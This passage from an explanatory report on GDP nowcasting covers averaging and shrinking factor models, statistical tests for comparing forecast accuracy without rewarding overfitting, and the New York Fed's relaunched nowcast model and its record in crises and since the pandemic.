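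In these results, averaging did better than these selection methods, but only about as well as always using one factor. The four models with one factor had an average ratio of 0.81 across the three months, compared with 0.80 for the equal-weight average of all 390 models.

Marcellino, Kuzin and Schumacher (2013) extended the comparison to six large industrialised countries. The accuracy of single models varied considerably over time. Choosing a model by information criteria could beat the benchmarks, but the results depended heavily on the method. The accuracy of the average was much more stable.

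### Averaging 49,152 factor models

*Nowcasting GDP with a large factor model space* (Eraslan and Schröder, 2019), a Bundesbank discussion paper, averages many factor models with drifting parameters to nowcast German GDP. Its published successor, *Nowcasting GDP with a pool of factor models* (Eraslan and Schröder, 2023), nowcasts US GDP using real-time data. Every model includes GDP and four standard monthly series. The models cover every possible combination of 14 other indicators, with one, two or three factors, which gives 3 × 2¹⁴ = 49,152 specifications.

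They estimated all of these in four versions: with constant parameters, with drifting parameters, with changing volatility, and with both drifting parameters and changing volatility. Each model's weight in the average depended on its past absolute errors, with an error from a year earlier counting about two-thirds as much as a new one. The table compares the averages with a single model that uses all the indicators. It shows mean absolute errors, in percentage points, for quarterly growth from 2010 to 2019, averaged over the three months in which each forecast was made.

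| Version | Nowcast, one model | Nowcast, average | Two quarters ahead, one model | Two quarters ahead, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant parameters | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Drifting parameters | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Changing volatility | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Eraslan and Schröder write that averaging improved all the models, but it made the constant-parameter model's nowcasts slightly better in the first month of the quarter and slightly worse in the other two. Averaging helped most with forecasts two quarters ahead from the model with drifting parameters, but only enough to match the constant-parameter model.

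The gains are probably small partly because the models share five series and an estimation method, so they tend to make errors in the same quarters. The setup also forced the drifting models to drift at least a little, even if the data favoured constant parameters. The forgetting factor controls the drift, and a value of 1 means constant parameters. It was re-tuned after every GDP release, but only over values from 0.90 to 0.99. The inverse gamma prior has the same effect. Models were also averaged only within each version, so the test does not show whether combining constant and drifting models would have done better.

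The spread of the 49,152 nowcasts was also too narrow to serve as a density forecast; similar models can produce nowcasts that are close together but all wrong.

### Changing weights for the euro area

Onorante and Raftery (2018), in *Dynamic Model Averaging in Large Model Spaces Using Dynamic Occam's Window*, averaged ordinary regressions instead of factor models. Their 27 possible predictors allow about 134 million combinations. After each GDP figure, they updated the weight of every model k that they were tracking:

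new weight of k ∝ old weight of k × density that k gave to the actual figure

The procedure then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two models start with equal weights and give densities of 0.30 and 0.20 to the actual figure, their weights become 60% and 40%. Before the next quarter, the procedure raises every weight to the power of 0.99 and rescales again, which moves the weights slightly back towards equality. At each step, it drops models with very small weights and tries new ones that differ from the remaining models by one predictor.

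The models nowcast GDP growth over four quarters in a pseudo real-time test from 2003 to early 2014. Since the previous quarter's GDP was already known, only the latest quarter's growth was uncertain. The mean absolute error was 0.33 percentage points for the average, 0.35 for always using the model with the highest weight, and 0.59 for an autoregression. Averaging improved on selection by only about 6%, so most of the gain over the autoregression came from using the indicators.

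A single regression with all the predictors either could not be estimated or performed very poorly. Letting the parameters drift as well made the average less accurate because it then reacted too strongly to the financial crisis. Onorante and Raftery infer that the set of useful predictors changed during the crisis, rather than the coefficients. The test included no factor model, so it supports averaging regressions but not replacing a factor model with an average.

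Attolico also found that, for Singapore, averages of preselected machine-learning models reduced nowcast errors further than the single models did. He tried simple averages and two kinds of weighted averages, with weights based on past accuracy.

### Choosing the tightness and the pool

Critics of shrinkage object that the forecaster still has to choose its strength. Goulet Coulombe acknowledges that this choice can greatly change a drifting model's forecasts and explains much of the cynicism about such models. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance*, the entire art of estimating them is "the disciplined choice of that one number". A forecaster could adjust the strength until past nowcasts look good, just as they could keep trying different numbers of factors.

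Goulet Coulombe chooses λ by cross-validation. The forecaster leaves out part of the data, estimates the model on the rest with several values of λ, and keeps the value that gives the best predictions for the omitted part. With this method, he found sizeable forecasting gains for interest rates and inflation. Bayesian forecasters can instead give the tightness its own prior and estimate it with the other parameters.

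Neither method adds GDP observations, so the estimated tightness will be imprecise. But one imprecise number can add less error than dozens of imprecise coefficients. In the example with ten coefficients, using the wrong w raised the mean squared error by at most 0.04, while using the large model when the small one was correct raised it by 0.25.

The corresponding objection to averaging is that the weights are estimated with error. Equal weights avoid this, but then the choice of models determines the result. If a pool contains 99 near-copies of one model and one other model, the equal-weight average is almost the same as the copied model's forecast. Averaging within groups first, as Kuzin and colleagues did, reduces this problem, but the forecaster still has to define the groups.

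### Explaining an average to policymakers

A central bank also has to explain why its nowcast changed. This is still straightforward when it averages models with fixed weights. If a surprise in retail sales adds 0.1 points to one model's nowcast and 0.3 to another's, it adds 0.2 to their equal-weight average.

Changing weights are harder to explain, because they can move the nowcast without any news about the current quarter. Suppose one model shows growth of 1% and another 3%. If last quarter's GDP release shifts the weights from 50/50 to 60/40, the average falls from 2.0% to 1.8% even if neither model's nowcast has changed.

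Forecasters can summarise a large pool by adding up the weights of all the models that contain a given indicator. Using this method, Onorante and Raftery found that industrial production was the most important early indicator of real activity in the euro area. For the US, Eraslan and Schröder found that retail sales, new orders, consumer sentiment and interest rates gained weight during the pandemic. They warn that an indicator may get a high weight only because it stands in for something missing from the data. A shrunk factor model is easier to explain than a pool because it is a single model.

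## How to compare specifications without rewarding overfitting

Shrinkage and averaging leave forecasters with fewer choices, but they still have to decide which features to include and how strongly to shrink them. Past errors are a good guide to these choices only if the models differ in just the feature being tested and the forecaster did not use the test quarters to design them.

### Setting up the comparison

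A forecaster testing whether a drifting trend improves a one-factor model of US GDP growth first chooses which GDP release to nowcast, before computing any errors. The New York Fed's nowcasts were much closer to the advance estimate than to the third, so comparing one model with the advance estimate and the other with the third could show a large gain where there is none. Choosing the release after seeing the results is also risky, because the new model may do better on one of them by chance.

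Both models should use the same series and produce their nowcasts on the same dates. In Antolin-Diaz and colleagues' full US model, the RMSE fell by 11% between the middle and the end of the quarter, so a competing model could look that much better just because its nowcasts were made six weeks later.

The models should also be compared on the same data vintages, the ones available at the time of each nowcast. Statistical offices revise some indicators using information that also enters GDP, so a model that gives these indicators a large weight looks more accurate in a test on revised data than it could have been in practice.

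A different estimation window can also produce a false gain. A basic model estimated on 50 years of data will not capture a slowdown in trend growth, while the same model estimated on the last 15 years may capture most of it. If a forecaster estimates the model with the drifting trend on the shorter window and compares it with the basic model estimated on the longer one, they may credit the drifting trend with an improvement that came from the window.

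The forecaster then changes one feature at a time. In the US test, the trend and changing volatility always entered together, so their separate effects remain unknown. Order also matters, because a feature may help only if another is already in the model. Four features give 16 combinations. If that is too many to run, the forecaster can add each feature alone to the basic model and remove each one alone from the full model, which takes ten runs, including the basic and full models.

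The benchmark should be a strong simple model that has been tuned as much as its rivals. Otherwise a new model's gain may only reflect flaws in the benchmark. Part of the full US model's lead over the basic factor model came from such flaws. An autoregression, a one-factor model with lags and an equal-weight average are reasonable benchmarks, and a new model should beat the best of them.

Finally, the forecaster tunes the models on earlier years and reserves the last period for testing. For example, the forecaster could first estimate the models on data for 1985 to 1999, then choose the number of factors, the shrinkage and the series by comparing nowcast errors in 2000 to 2012. The final test would use 2013 to 2025 and run only once. The models can still update their parameters as new data arrive, but the choices made in tuning stay fixed. Random starting values and numerical methods also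 stay fixed, since the choice of equation solver decided whether the Korean neural network beat its benchmark.

Without a final period kept out of model selection, selection makes lucky models look more accurate than they are. Suppose 20 equally good models have a true mean squared error of 4.0, and the error measured for each over 80 quarters has an independent standard error of 0.28. The lowest of the 20 measured errors will be about 3.5 on average. The selected model then appears to have an RMSE of 1.87, although its true RMSE is 2.0, and its advantage will disappear in new quarters. The Dutch search over 360 specifications did not keep out a final period.

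### Hindsight in the design

An economist who adds a severe-recession state to a model in 2015 knows what happened in 2008. Estimating the model on a 2007 data vintage keeps later data out of the parameters, but the decision to include that state still reflects knowledge of the crisis, so a test that covers 2008 is not fully out of sample. The same applies to the New York Fed's reconstructed nowcasts for 2006 to 2019, which come from a model relaunched in 2023.

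Forecasters can limit this problem by writing down a rule for adding features and rerunning it on every past vintage. For Germany, statistical criteria first favoured a third state in November 2008, so a forecaster following them would have entered the crisis with a two-state model. Some hindsight still remains, because the list of candidate features also reflects later experience. Testing the finished design on another country helps less than it seems to, because the crisis hit most countries at once.

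The cleanest solution is to publish the specification and wait for new data to test it on. But by December 2026, a model published at the end of 2023 could be tested on only 11 new quarters of US GDP.

### Choosing series before the test

The effect of selection on measured accuracy is clearest when a study reports errors both for the years used to select the specification and for later years. Rünstler (2016) did this for the choice of data series in the European Central Bank working paper *On the design of data sets for forecasting with dynamic factor models*. Several earlier studies had found that factor models forecast better with fewer, well-chosen series, but most chose the series using data from the evaluation period. Rünstler chose them using data up to the end of 2000 and tested them on later years.

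The paper compares two selection methods. Least angle regression (LARS) adds one series at a time, choosing the one most closely correlated with the part of GDP growth that the series already selected don't explain. It increases the coefficients gradually to limit overfitting. The other method starts with all the series and repeatedly drops the one with the smallest weight in the factor model's GDP prediction.

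Rünstler first tested series selection on simulated data with 100 series and one true factor, using one half of each sample for selection and the other for testing. When the series had independent noise, keeping all 100 was best. LARS kept about 21 on average and appeared to lower the RMSE by 11% in the selection half, from 0.66 to 0.59, but in the test half its RMSE was 0.69, compared with 0.68 for all the series. When the noise had a correlation of 0.3 across series, selection helped, but in a typical case the gain from LARS fell from about 12% in the selection half to 7% in the test half.

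The real data were about 70 monthly series each for the euro area, Germany and France. The series were revised data, with publication delays imitated. The table shows the RMSE of each method's GDP nowcasts divided by the RMSE of a forecast of average growth. Each method uses the number of series that worked best for it up to 2000.

| Economy | Series | Up to 2000 | 2001–07 | 2010–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
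| Euro area | All | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| Euro area | 30 by LARS | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Euro area | 15 by model weights | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Germany | All | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Germany | 10 by LARS | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Germany | 15 by model weights | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| France | All | 0.82 | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| France | 30 by LARS | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| France | 50 by model weights | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

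Up to 2000, LARS seemed to improve the nowcasts by 9 to 11% in all three economies. The gain lasted in the euro area, but in Germany LARS made the nowcasts worse in both later periods. In France it made them 9% worse before the crisis and 19% better after it. With selection by model weights, the early gains were smaller for Germany and France but more reliable, although the French result for 2010 to 2014 depends on the number of series. Selections of 40, 50 and 60 series did equally well up to 2000, but the one with 40 later did no better than the full data set.

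The two test periods cover only 28 and 18 quarters and exclude the crisis. Rünstler reports no significance tests, because each selection is a subset of the full data set and valid tests would have required a lot of computation. The individual differences are therefore uncertain, but the German and French results show why a gain measured on the selection years is not enough.

### Testing whether a lead could be luck

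Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test in 1995. For each quarter t, it takes the difference between the squared errors of two models, called the loss difference:

dₜ = e₁ₜ² − e₂ₜ²

If model 2 is more accurate, the average of d is positive. With T quarters, the Diebold-Mariano statistic divides that average by its standard error:

DM = √T × d̄ / ω̂, where ω̂² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁)

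Here γ₀ is the variance of d, γⱼ is the covariance of d with its value j quarters earlier, and h is the forecast horizon. If last quarter's GDP is known when the forecaster makes the nowcast, h is 1 and only γ₀ remains. If it isn't known, h is 2, because the same surprise can affect two successive nowcasts.

In small samples, this statistic finds too many differences. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed a correction that is now standard:

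corrected DM = √(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) × d̄ / ω̂

The corrected Diebold-Mariano test uses Student's t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom instead of the normal distribution, where T is the number of forecasts. For example, if two models have RMSEs of 2.0 and 1.9 over 40 quarters, their average difference in squared error is 4.00 − 3.61 = 0.39. If the quarterly differences have a standard deviation of 2.5 and the forecast horizon h is 1, the corrected statistic is √39 × 0.39/2.5 = 0.97. If the models were equally accurate, the second would lead by at least this much about 17% of the time.

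The correction matters more at longer horizons. With 16 forecasts made six quarters ahead, it lowers the statistic by about a third. The estimate of ω² can also be negative in such cases, and the statistic then cannot be computed. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) reports that this happened in about 20% of simulations with 16 such forecasts and more than 40% with eight. Nowcasts with h = 1 do not have this problem.

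The statistic also limits the influence of a single crisis. If two models have equal errors in every quarter but one, the corrected statistic for h = 1 is 1, which is not significant at any usual level. The size of the lead in that quarter doesn't matter, because a larger lead raises the average and the standard deviation in proportion. But if one model leads by the same amount in three of 80 quarters and ties in the rest, the statistic is 1.75, which is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

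For density forecasts, the same test works with differences in the log score or the CRPS instead of squared errors.

### How many quarters a test needs

An insignificant result does not show that two models are equally good. A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of quarters needed is about

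T = ((1.645 + 0.842) × standard deviation of d / true average of d)²

The 1.645 is the critical value, and the 0.842 provides the 80% power. To detect a fall in RMSE from 2.0 to 1.9 when d has a standard deviation of 2.5, the forecaster needs

T = (2.487 × 2.5 / 0.39)² ≈ 250 quarters

or more than 60 years. The table shows the power of shorter tests.

| Quarters in the test | Probability of detecting the gain |
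|---|---|
| 11 | 13% |
| 40 | 26% |
| 80 | 40% |
| 160 | 63% |

Even these figures depend on the models making similar mistakes. With normally distributed errors, a standard deviation of 2.5 implies a correlation of about 0.95 between the models' errors. If the correlation were 0.90, the forecaster would need about 460 quarters. Changing one feature at a time also helps, because similar models have more highly correlated errors.

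Low power also makes significant results misleading. With 80 quarters, the average loss difference has a standard error of 0.28, so the difference has to exceed 0.46 to be significant. The true difference in the example is only 0.39, so every study that found a significant gain would overstate it. If journals published only those studies, all the published gains would be too large.

### When one model contains the other

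Most of the relevant comparisons are between nested models, in which the larger model becomes the smaller one if some parameters are zero. For example, a two-factor model becomes a one-factor model when all the loadings on the second factor are zero. If those parameters really are zero, estimating them raises the larger model's expected errors, so a standard test of equal errors is biased against the larger model.

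Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, correct for this. Let ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ be the nowcasts from the small and large models. Since e₂ = e₁ + (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂), the loss difference is

e₁² − e₂² = −2e₁(ŷ₁ − ŷ₂) − (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)²

If the small model is correct, its error is unrelated to the gap between the nowcasts, so the first term averages about zero. The second term is never positive and measures the noise from the extra parameters. Clark and West remove it by adding the squared gap back:

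fₜ = e₁ₜ² − [e₂ₜ² − (ŷ₁ₜ − ŷ₂ₜ)²]

They then test whether the average of f is above zero. In 48 sets of simulations, a test at the 10% level without the adjustment typically found a false gain less than 1% of the time, so it was far too strict. With the adjustment, the rate was about 8%.

Todd Clark and Michael McCracken derived the exact distribution of the adjusted statistic in 2001, and it is not normal. For quarterly nowcasts with one-step errors and constant error variance, it depends on the number of extra parameters, the length of the test period relative to the first estimation sample, and whether that sample expands or rolls forward. Clark and West found that normal critical values are close enough in almost all the cases Clark and McCracken tabulated. But the theory covers regressions estimated by least squares, so the result is only a rough guide for a Bayesian factor model.

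The adjustment also changes what the comparison tests. The table repeats the earlier example, with ten extra coefficients and 80 quarters of data, and includes the expected value of the Clark-West difference.

| Variance the ten terms really explain | Error, small model | Error, large model | Raw difference | Clark-West difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.25 | −0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 2.00 | 2.08 | −0.08 | 0.30 |
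| 0.30 | 2.00 | 1.91 | 0.09 | 0.60 |

In the middle row, the small model nowcasts better, but with enough test quarters the Clark-West test would still favour the ten terms. A significant Clark-West result is evidence that a feature has predictive content, but including that feature may not lower the RMSE.

Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, test the accuracy of forecasts made with estimated parameters, so the comparison includes estimation error. They compare forecasting methods, which include the model, how it is estimated and the length of the estimation window. The approach handles nested and non-nested models in the same way and allows Bayesian estimation, so a forecaster can use it to compare the same factor model with and without shrinkage. One version tests whether information available today predicts which method will be more accurate next.

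The test requires estimation error that does not fade, which usually means estimating on a rolling window of fixed length. But if the parameters are estimated only once, the same estimation error affects every nowcast, so one method can be consistently ahead in a given sample even if neither is better on average across samples. *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2020) gives an example in which the statistic grows without limit although the two methods are equally accurate by the test's own definition. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2019), an earlier simulation study, found that the tests can work well in large enough samples, but nowcasters seldom have samples that large.

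Two factor models can also overlap without either containing the other. For example, both may have a global factor, while one adds a survey factor and the other a labour factor. If neither added factor matters, the models become almost identical, and both the average loss difference and its standard error approach zero. *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) deals with this by adding a small random amount to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold-Mariano statistic.

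### Testing many models at once

All these tests assume that the forecaster compares two models chosen in advance. Suppose instead that a forecaster tests 20 models against a benchmark at the 5% level, that all 20 are exactly as good as the benchmark, and that the tests are independent. The probability of at least one false winner is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each model then has to pass at the 0.25% level, which raises the critical value from 1.645 to 2.81. In the earlier power example, the number of quarters needed would rise from about 250 to about 550.

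This is too strict for factor models that use similar data. If the 20 test statistics had a correlation of 0.9 with one another, the probability of a false winner would be only about 14%. Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, takes these correlations into account. It starts from the best model's lead over the benchmark:

V = max over all models k of √T × d̄ₖ

where d̄ₖ is the benchmark's mean squared error minus that of model k. A computer then draws thousands of artificial samples by picking blocks of consecutive quarters at random, using the same quarters for every model. In each sample, it subtracts each model's actual average lead, so that no model is truly better, and records the largest lead that remains. If 12% of these largest leads exceed V, the p-value is 0.12.

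The list has to include every specification the forecaster tried, not just those in the final table. But adding many bad models can weaken the test, because a very noisy model may produce large leads in the artificial samples. Peter Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability reduces this problem by dividing each lead by its standard error and limiting the influence of models that are clearly worse than the benchmark. With 80 quarters, a model counts as clearly worse if it trails the benchmark by more than about 1.7 standard errors.

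A significant result from either test means that at least one model beats the benchmark. In 2005, Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf developed a stepwise method that identifies which ones do. The model confidence set, which Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason introduced in 2011, needs no benchmark. It tests whether all the models are equally accurate, removes the worst one if they are not, and repeats this until the test no longer finds a difference. At the 10% level, the remaining set contains the best model with at least 90% probability in large samples. With little data, the set may contain nearly every model, and ranking them would then imply differences that the data can't establish.

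Standard versions of these tests do not solve the problem of nested models. A search over factors, lags and volatility usually starts from one basic model that all the others contain. In 2010, Kirstin Hubrich and Kenneth West proposed comparing a small group of such models with the basic model using the largest of the adjusted statistics.

### When the gain changes over time

An average over the whole test can hide a gain that lasted only a few years. The easiest way to see such a gain is to plot a running total of the loss differences. The line rises while the new model is more accurate and falls while it is less accurate, and a single jump shows that one quarter produced most of the gain.

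Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi developed a formal version in 2010, called the fluctuation test. It computes a statistic like Diebold and Mariano's for every window of m consecutive quarters:

Fₜ = (sum of d over the m quarters around t) / (ω̂ × √m)

where ω̂ comes from the whole test period. Looking at many windows gives luck more chances, so the critical value is higher. If each window covers 30% of the test, it is about 3.0 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, instead of 1.96.

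Suppose a test has 80 quarters and d has a standard deviation of 2.5. If the new model's mean squared error is 2.0 lower in one stretch of 24 quarters and no different in the other 56, the overall average gain is 0.6 and the corrected DM statistic is 2.1. The fluctuation statistic is 3.9 for that stretch and close to zero in windows far from it, so the forecaster can see that the model has no general advantage.

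But the fluctuation test also needs large differences to detect a change. If the model's mean squared error is lower by 1.0 for the first 40 quarters and higher by 1.0 for the next 40, the DM statistic is zero. The fluctuation statistic with the same windows reaches only about 2.0 in each direction, so the fluctuation test would usually miss the change too.

Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that when the gap in accuracy varies over time, the standard Diebold-Mariano test becomes too cautious and can lose power, because the usual variance estimate treats part of that variation as noise. They propose a different estimate to correct this.

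### Do out-of-sample tests guard against overfitting?

Econometricians disagree about whether splitting the sample is worth the loss of data. Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, argue that it offers no special protection against data mining. Ordinary in-sample tests already allow for the number of coefficients, so adding irrelevant variables does not by itself produce false findings. The danger comes from trying many models and reporting the best, which a researcher can do just as easily out of sample, since every model's errors are known once the exercise is finished. With critical values that allow for this search, both kinds of test are equally reliable in large samples, and the in-sample test often has more power because it uses all the data. Inoue and Kilian (2005), the published version, also conclude that neither data mining nor unmodelled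 structural change plausibly explains why in-sample tests find predictability more often than out-of-sample tests.

Diebold shares much of this view. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015), he writes that the Diebold-Mariano test was intended for comparing forecasts, not models. To compare models, he prefers simpler methods that use the full sample.

A result by Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, makes the cost of splitting the sample precise. For nested regressions with constant error variance, re-estimated every quarter, the larger model's total reduction in squared error, divided by the error variance, is approximately

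W(full sample) − W(first part) + q × ln(ρ)

W is the Wald statistic for the q extra coefficients, which for one coefficient is the square of its t-statistic. The forecaster sets aside the first part of the sample, a share ρ, for the initial estimation. Suppose the sample is split in half and one extra coefficient has a t-statistic of 3.0 in the full sample. The table shows two ways this t-statistic could arise.

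| t-statistic, first half | t-statistic, second half | Out-of-sample gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.2 | −0.7 |
| 1.2 | 3.0 | 6.8 |

The full-sample evidence is the same in both rows, but the larger model loses slightly in one and wins clearly in the other. Diebold (2013) concludes that, at least in the settings Hansen and Timmermann study, out-of-sample comparison greatly reduces power and has no extra benefit. This is a strong objection if the coefficient is constant. If the coefficient may have changed, the difference between the rows is useful, because a forecaster cares more about whether the feature still works than about the full-sample evidence.

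Out-of-sample tests are useful because overfitted models do worse in new data. Hansen (2010), in *A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models*, compares an estimated model with the same model at its true parameter values. In the simplest example, where the parameter is an average, suppose the estimate gives a sum of squared errors 4 units lower than the true average does in the sample. In a new sample of the same size, it will give a sum 4 units higher, on average. The usual formulas average the effect of overfitting over all samples, but Hansen shows that it also depends on the particular sample: the more of a model's good fit is due to chance, the worse the model will do afterwards. Choosing the best-fitting of many models therefore tends to select those with the most of what Hansen calls "deceptive noise".

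An unnecessarily large model tends to predict new data worse than a smaller one, so it is much less likely to win by chance out of sample than in sample. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, simulated regressions with four useless predictors and set a fixed threshold for beating a model without any. In sample, a single regression had a 5% chance of passing the threshold. Choosing the best four from a pool of 25 predictors raised that chance above 70%. Out of sample, the chance reached 5% only when the best regression was chosen from a pool of 20 predictors, which allows 4,845 different regressions.

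Hansen and Timmermann's result is consistent with Inoue and Kilian's because they use different critical values. Inoue and Kilian assume critical values adjusted for each test, whereas Hansen and Timmermann use a standard threshold, which is too strict for a large model out of sample. That strictness provides the extra protection against overfitting and also reduces the test's power. Hansen and Timmermann acknowledge that the Clark-West adjustment weakens this protection because it compensates large models for their complexity.

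The protection also depends on choosing the sample split in advance. Hansen and Timmermann report that trying different split points and keeping the best can raise the rate of false findings from 5% to more than 20%. Trying different estimation window lengths creates the same problem. In *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, Inoue and Rossi propose tests that cover a range of lengths instead of one.

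The strongest argument for comparing nowcasting models out of sample is that it tests whether added complexity improves forecasts. The US results of Miranda and colleagues showed that extra factors can greatly improve the likelihood without lowering forecast errors. A full-sample test can show that a second factor exists, but not whether a forecaster with 80 quarters of GDP can estimate its effect well enough to use it, or how well the model performs with missing months and later revisions. The raw difference in out-of-sample errors is a direct but imprecise measure of whether the factor helps under these conditions.

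Forecasters can still use the full sample as a check. Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both in-sample and out-of-sample results, because a model that forecasts best out of sample but fits poorly in sample probably did so by chance. Choosing a model by its out-of-sample errors is also inefficient, but bagging can considerably reduce the inefficiency, according to work by Keisuke Hirano and Jonathan Wright discussed in Diebold (2017). Bagging repeats the selection on many resampled versions of the data and averages the resulting forecasts, so a model that is only slightly better than the others no longer gets all the weight.

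### A short checklist

- Name the GDP release and the accuracy measure before computing any errors.
- Give every model the same series, vintages, nowcast dates and estimation window.
- Add and remove one feature at a time.
- Tune the simple benchmark as carefully as the new model.
- Choose the design on earlier years, then run the final test once.
- Note when each feature was invented and which test quarters came later.
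- Report the size of the gain and its uncertainty, not only a p-value.
- Use a test that suits nested models, and state whether it concerns predictive content or actual accuracy.
- Count every specification tried, including the discarded ones.
- Plot the running total of the loss differences.

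## Whether the gains appear in calm times, in crises or only in the probabilities

Adding a drifting trend to the basic model should lower errors in calm years. Outlier terms should matter little until the data are extreme, and changing volatility should mostly improve the probability bands. Averaging accuracy over calm quarters and a pandemic mixes these effects, so the most useful tests report accuracy by period, and separately for point and density forecasts.

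### The New York Fed's old and new models

The New York Fed suspended its first factor model in September 2021 because extreme pandemic data made it hard to estimate. The bank relaunched the nowcast in September 2023 with a drifting trend, changing volatility, outlier terms and a separate pandemic factor. Martín Almuzara, one of the model's developers, said in the announcement that the new features "significantly improve the forecasting performance of the model" (New York Fed, 2023).

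The bank's own figures show a smaller improvement before the pandemic. Almuzara and colleagues compared the two models over the 55 quarters from the second quarter of 2006 to the end of 2019. The table shows mean squared errors against the first and third GDP estimates.

| Time before the first GDP release | New model, first estimate | Old model, first estimate | New model, third estimate | Old model, third estimate |
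|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| One month | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| One day | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

Up to a month before the release, the models' accuracy differed by no more than 0.1. The new model was clearly ahead only on the day before the release, about four weeks after the quarter ended, when its RMSE was 7% lower measured against the first estimate and 8% lower measured against the third.

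Almuzara and colleagues report no significance tests. If the two models' errors were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the last-day gains of 0.2 and 0.4 would be about 1.2 and 1.4 standard errors, too small to rule out luck. Rounding adds uncertainty, since a published gap of 0.2 could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3.

The bank also changed many things at once. The old model used only the latest 15 years of data, so a drifting trend would have had less bias to correct. The new model uses all the data since 1985. The trend may have helped mainly by letting the bank use the older data, which contain more recessions.

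### The rebuilt model in 2008 and 2020

The same reconstruction shows how the new model would have performed in two crises. In early September 2008 its nowcast for the fourth quarter was 1.4%. By 10 October, several weeks after Lehman Brothers failed, it had risen to 2.7% because import prices were lower than forecast and, in the model, that pointed to stronger growth. The last nowcast was −2.6%. BEA's first estimate was −3.8% and its third was −6.3%, so the model got the direction right but understated the fall.

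The path for the second quarter of 2020 was far more dramatic.

| Update in 2020 | Nowcast for Q2 | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 April | 1.4% | |
| 3 April | −2.2% | New parameter estimates, with the pandemic factor |
| Mid-April | −16.4% | Two manufacturing surveys |
| Early May | −143.1% | April employment |
| Next update | −105.4% | A better survey and revised outlier terms |
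| Last nowcast | −36.6% | May employment and further outlier revisions |

BEA's first estimate was −32.9%. The model's reading of −143.1% is impossible, because an annual rate compounds the quarter's fall over a year and can't go below −100%, even if the economy stops producing altogether. The model is linear in growth rates, so it has no such floor. Its outlier terms can make a shock at most five times its usual size, which was probably too little for a month when about 20 million jobs disappeared.

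Liberty Street Economics, the bank's blog, presents this path as evidence of the model's flexibility. The last nowcast was fairly close for such a quarter, but the probability bands were too narrow. The 68% band narrowed from 6.5 points after the April re-estimation to 2.8 points by the end of the quarter, although the nowcast had moved by more than 120 points in between. The first GDP estimate was 3.7 points above the last nowcast, well outside a band of that width. For the third quarter, the last nowcast was 24.9% and the first GDP estimate was 33.1%, while the 68% band had narrowed to 2.7 points by the end of September. Changing volatility and outlier terms should help most with such bands, but the bands were still far too narrow in both quarters.

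The path also benefits from hindsight, because nobody could have known in April 2020 when to switch the pandemic factor off. For the first quarter, which included only the start of the lockdowns, the new model's last nowcast was 0.6%, compared with a first estimate of −4.8%. According to *Asymmetric uncertainty*, the old model's nowcast published in mid-April was −0.39%, so the new model would not have detected the downturn any better.

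### Errors since the pandemic

From the last quarter of 2020 to the first quarter of 2023, the new model's mean squared error on the day before the first GDP release was 7.7, almost six times its level before the pandemic. The largest error came in the first quarter of 2022, when the model nowcast growth of 4.1% and BEA reported a fall of 1.4%. Nowcasting 2% in each of these ten quarters, without using any data, would have given a mean squared error of 9.0. The indicators therefore improved the nowcast only slightly in this period. The bank's report gives no errors for the old model after 2019, so it is unclear whether the added features helped.

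The nowcast also became harder to interpret. It moved more than five times as much per quarter in 2021 and 2022 as in 2017 to 2019. Revised parameters and outlier terms, which change how the model treats old data, accounted for 19% of the movement, up from 6%.

By December 2026, the relaunched model had run for 13 completed quarters, from the third quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2026. The New York Fed still publishes it, but the accuracy tables by Almuzara and colleagues stop in early 2023. Econbrowser's *Nowcasts of GDP and "Core GDP"* (2025) warns that older comparisons with other nowcasts, such as one by Deutsche Bank from 2019, no longer apply because the model has changed so much.

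Individual quarters show both good and bad results. In late October 2024 the nowcast for the third quarter was 2.9%, as Jyotsna V reported in *NY Fed Staff Lowers Q3 & Q4 GDP Growth Estimates*, and BEA's first figure was 2.8%. The first quarter of 2025 went much worse. MishTalk, a personal blog on economics, lists the last forecasts before the release:

| Forecast for Q1 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|
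| New York Fed | 2.63% |
| Econoday consensus | 0.2% |
| Atlanta Fed (GDPNow) | −1.5% |
| BEA's first estimate | −0.3% |

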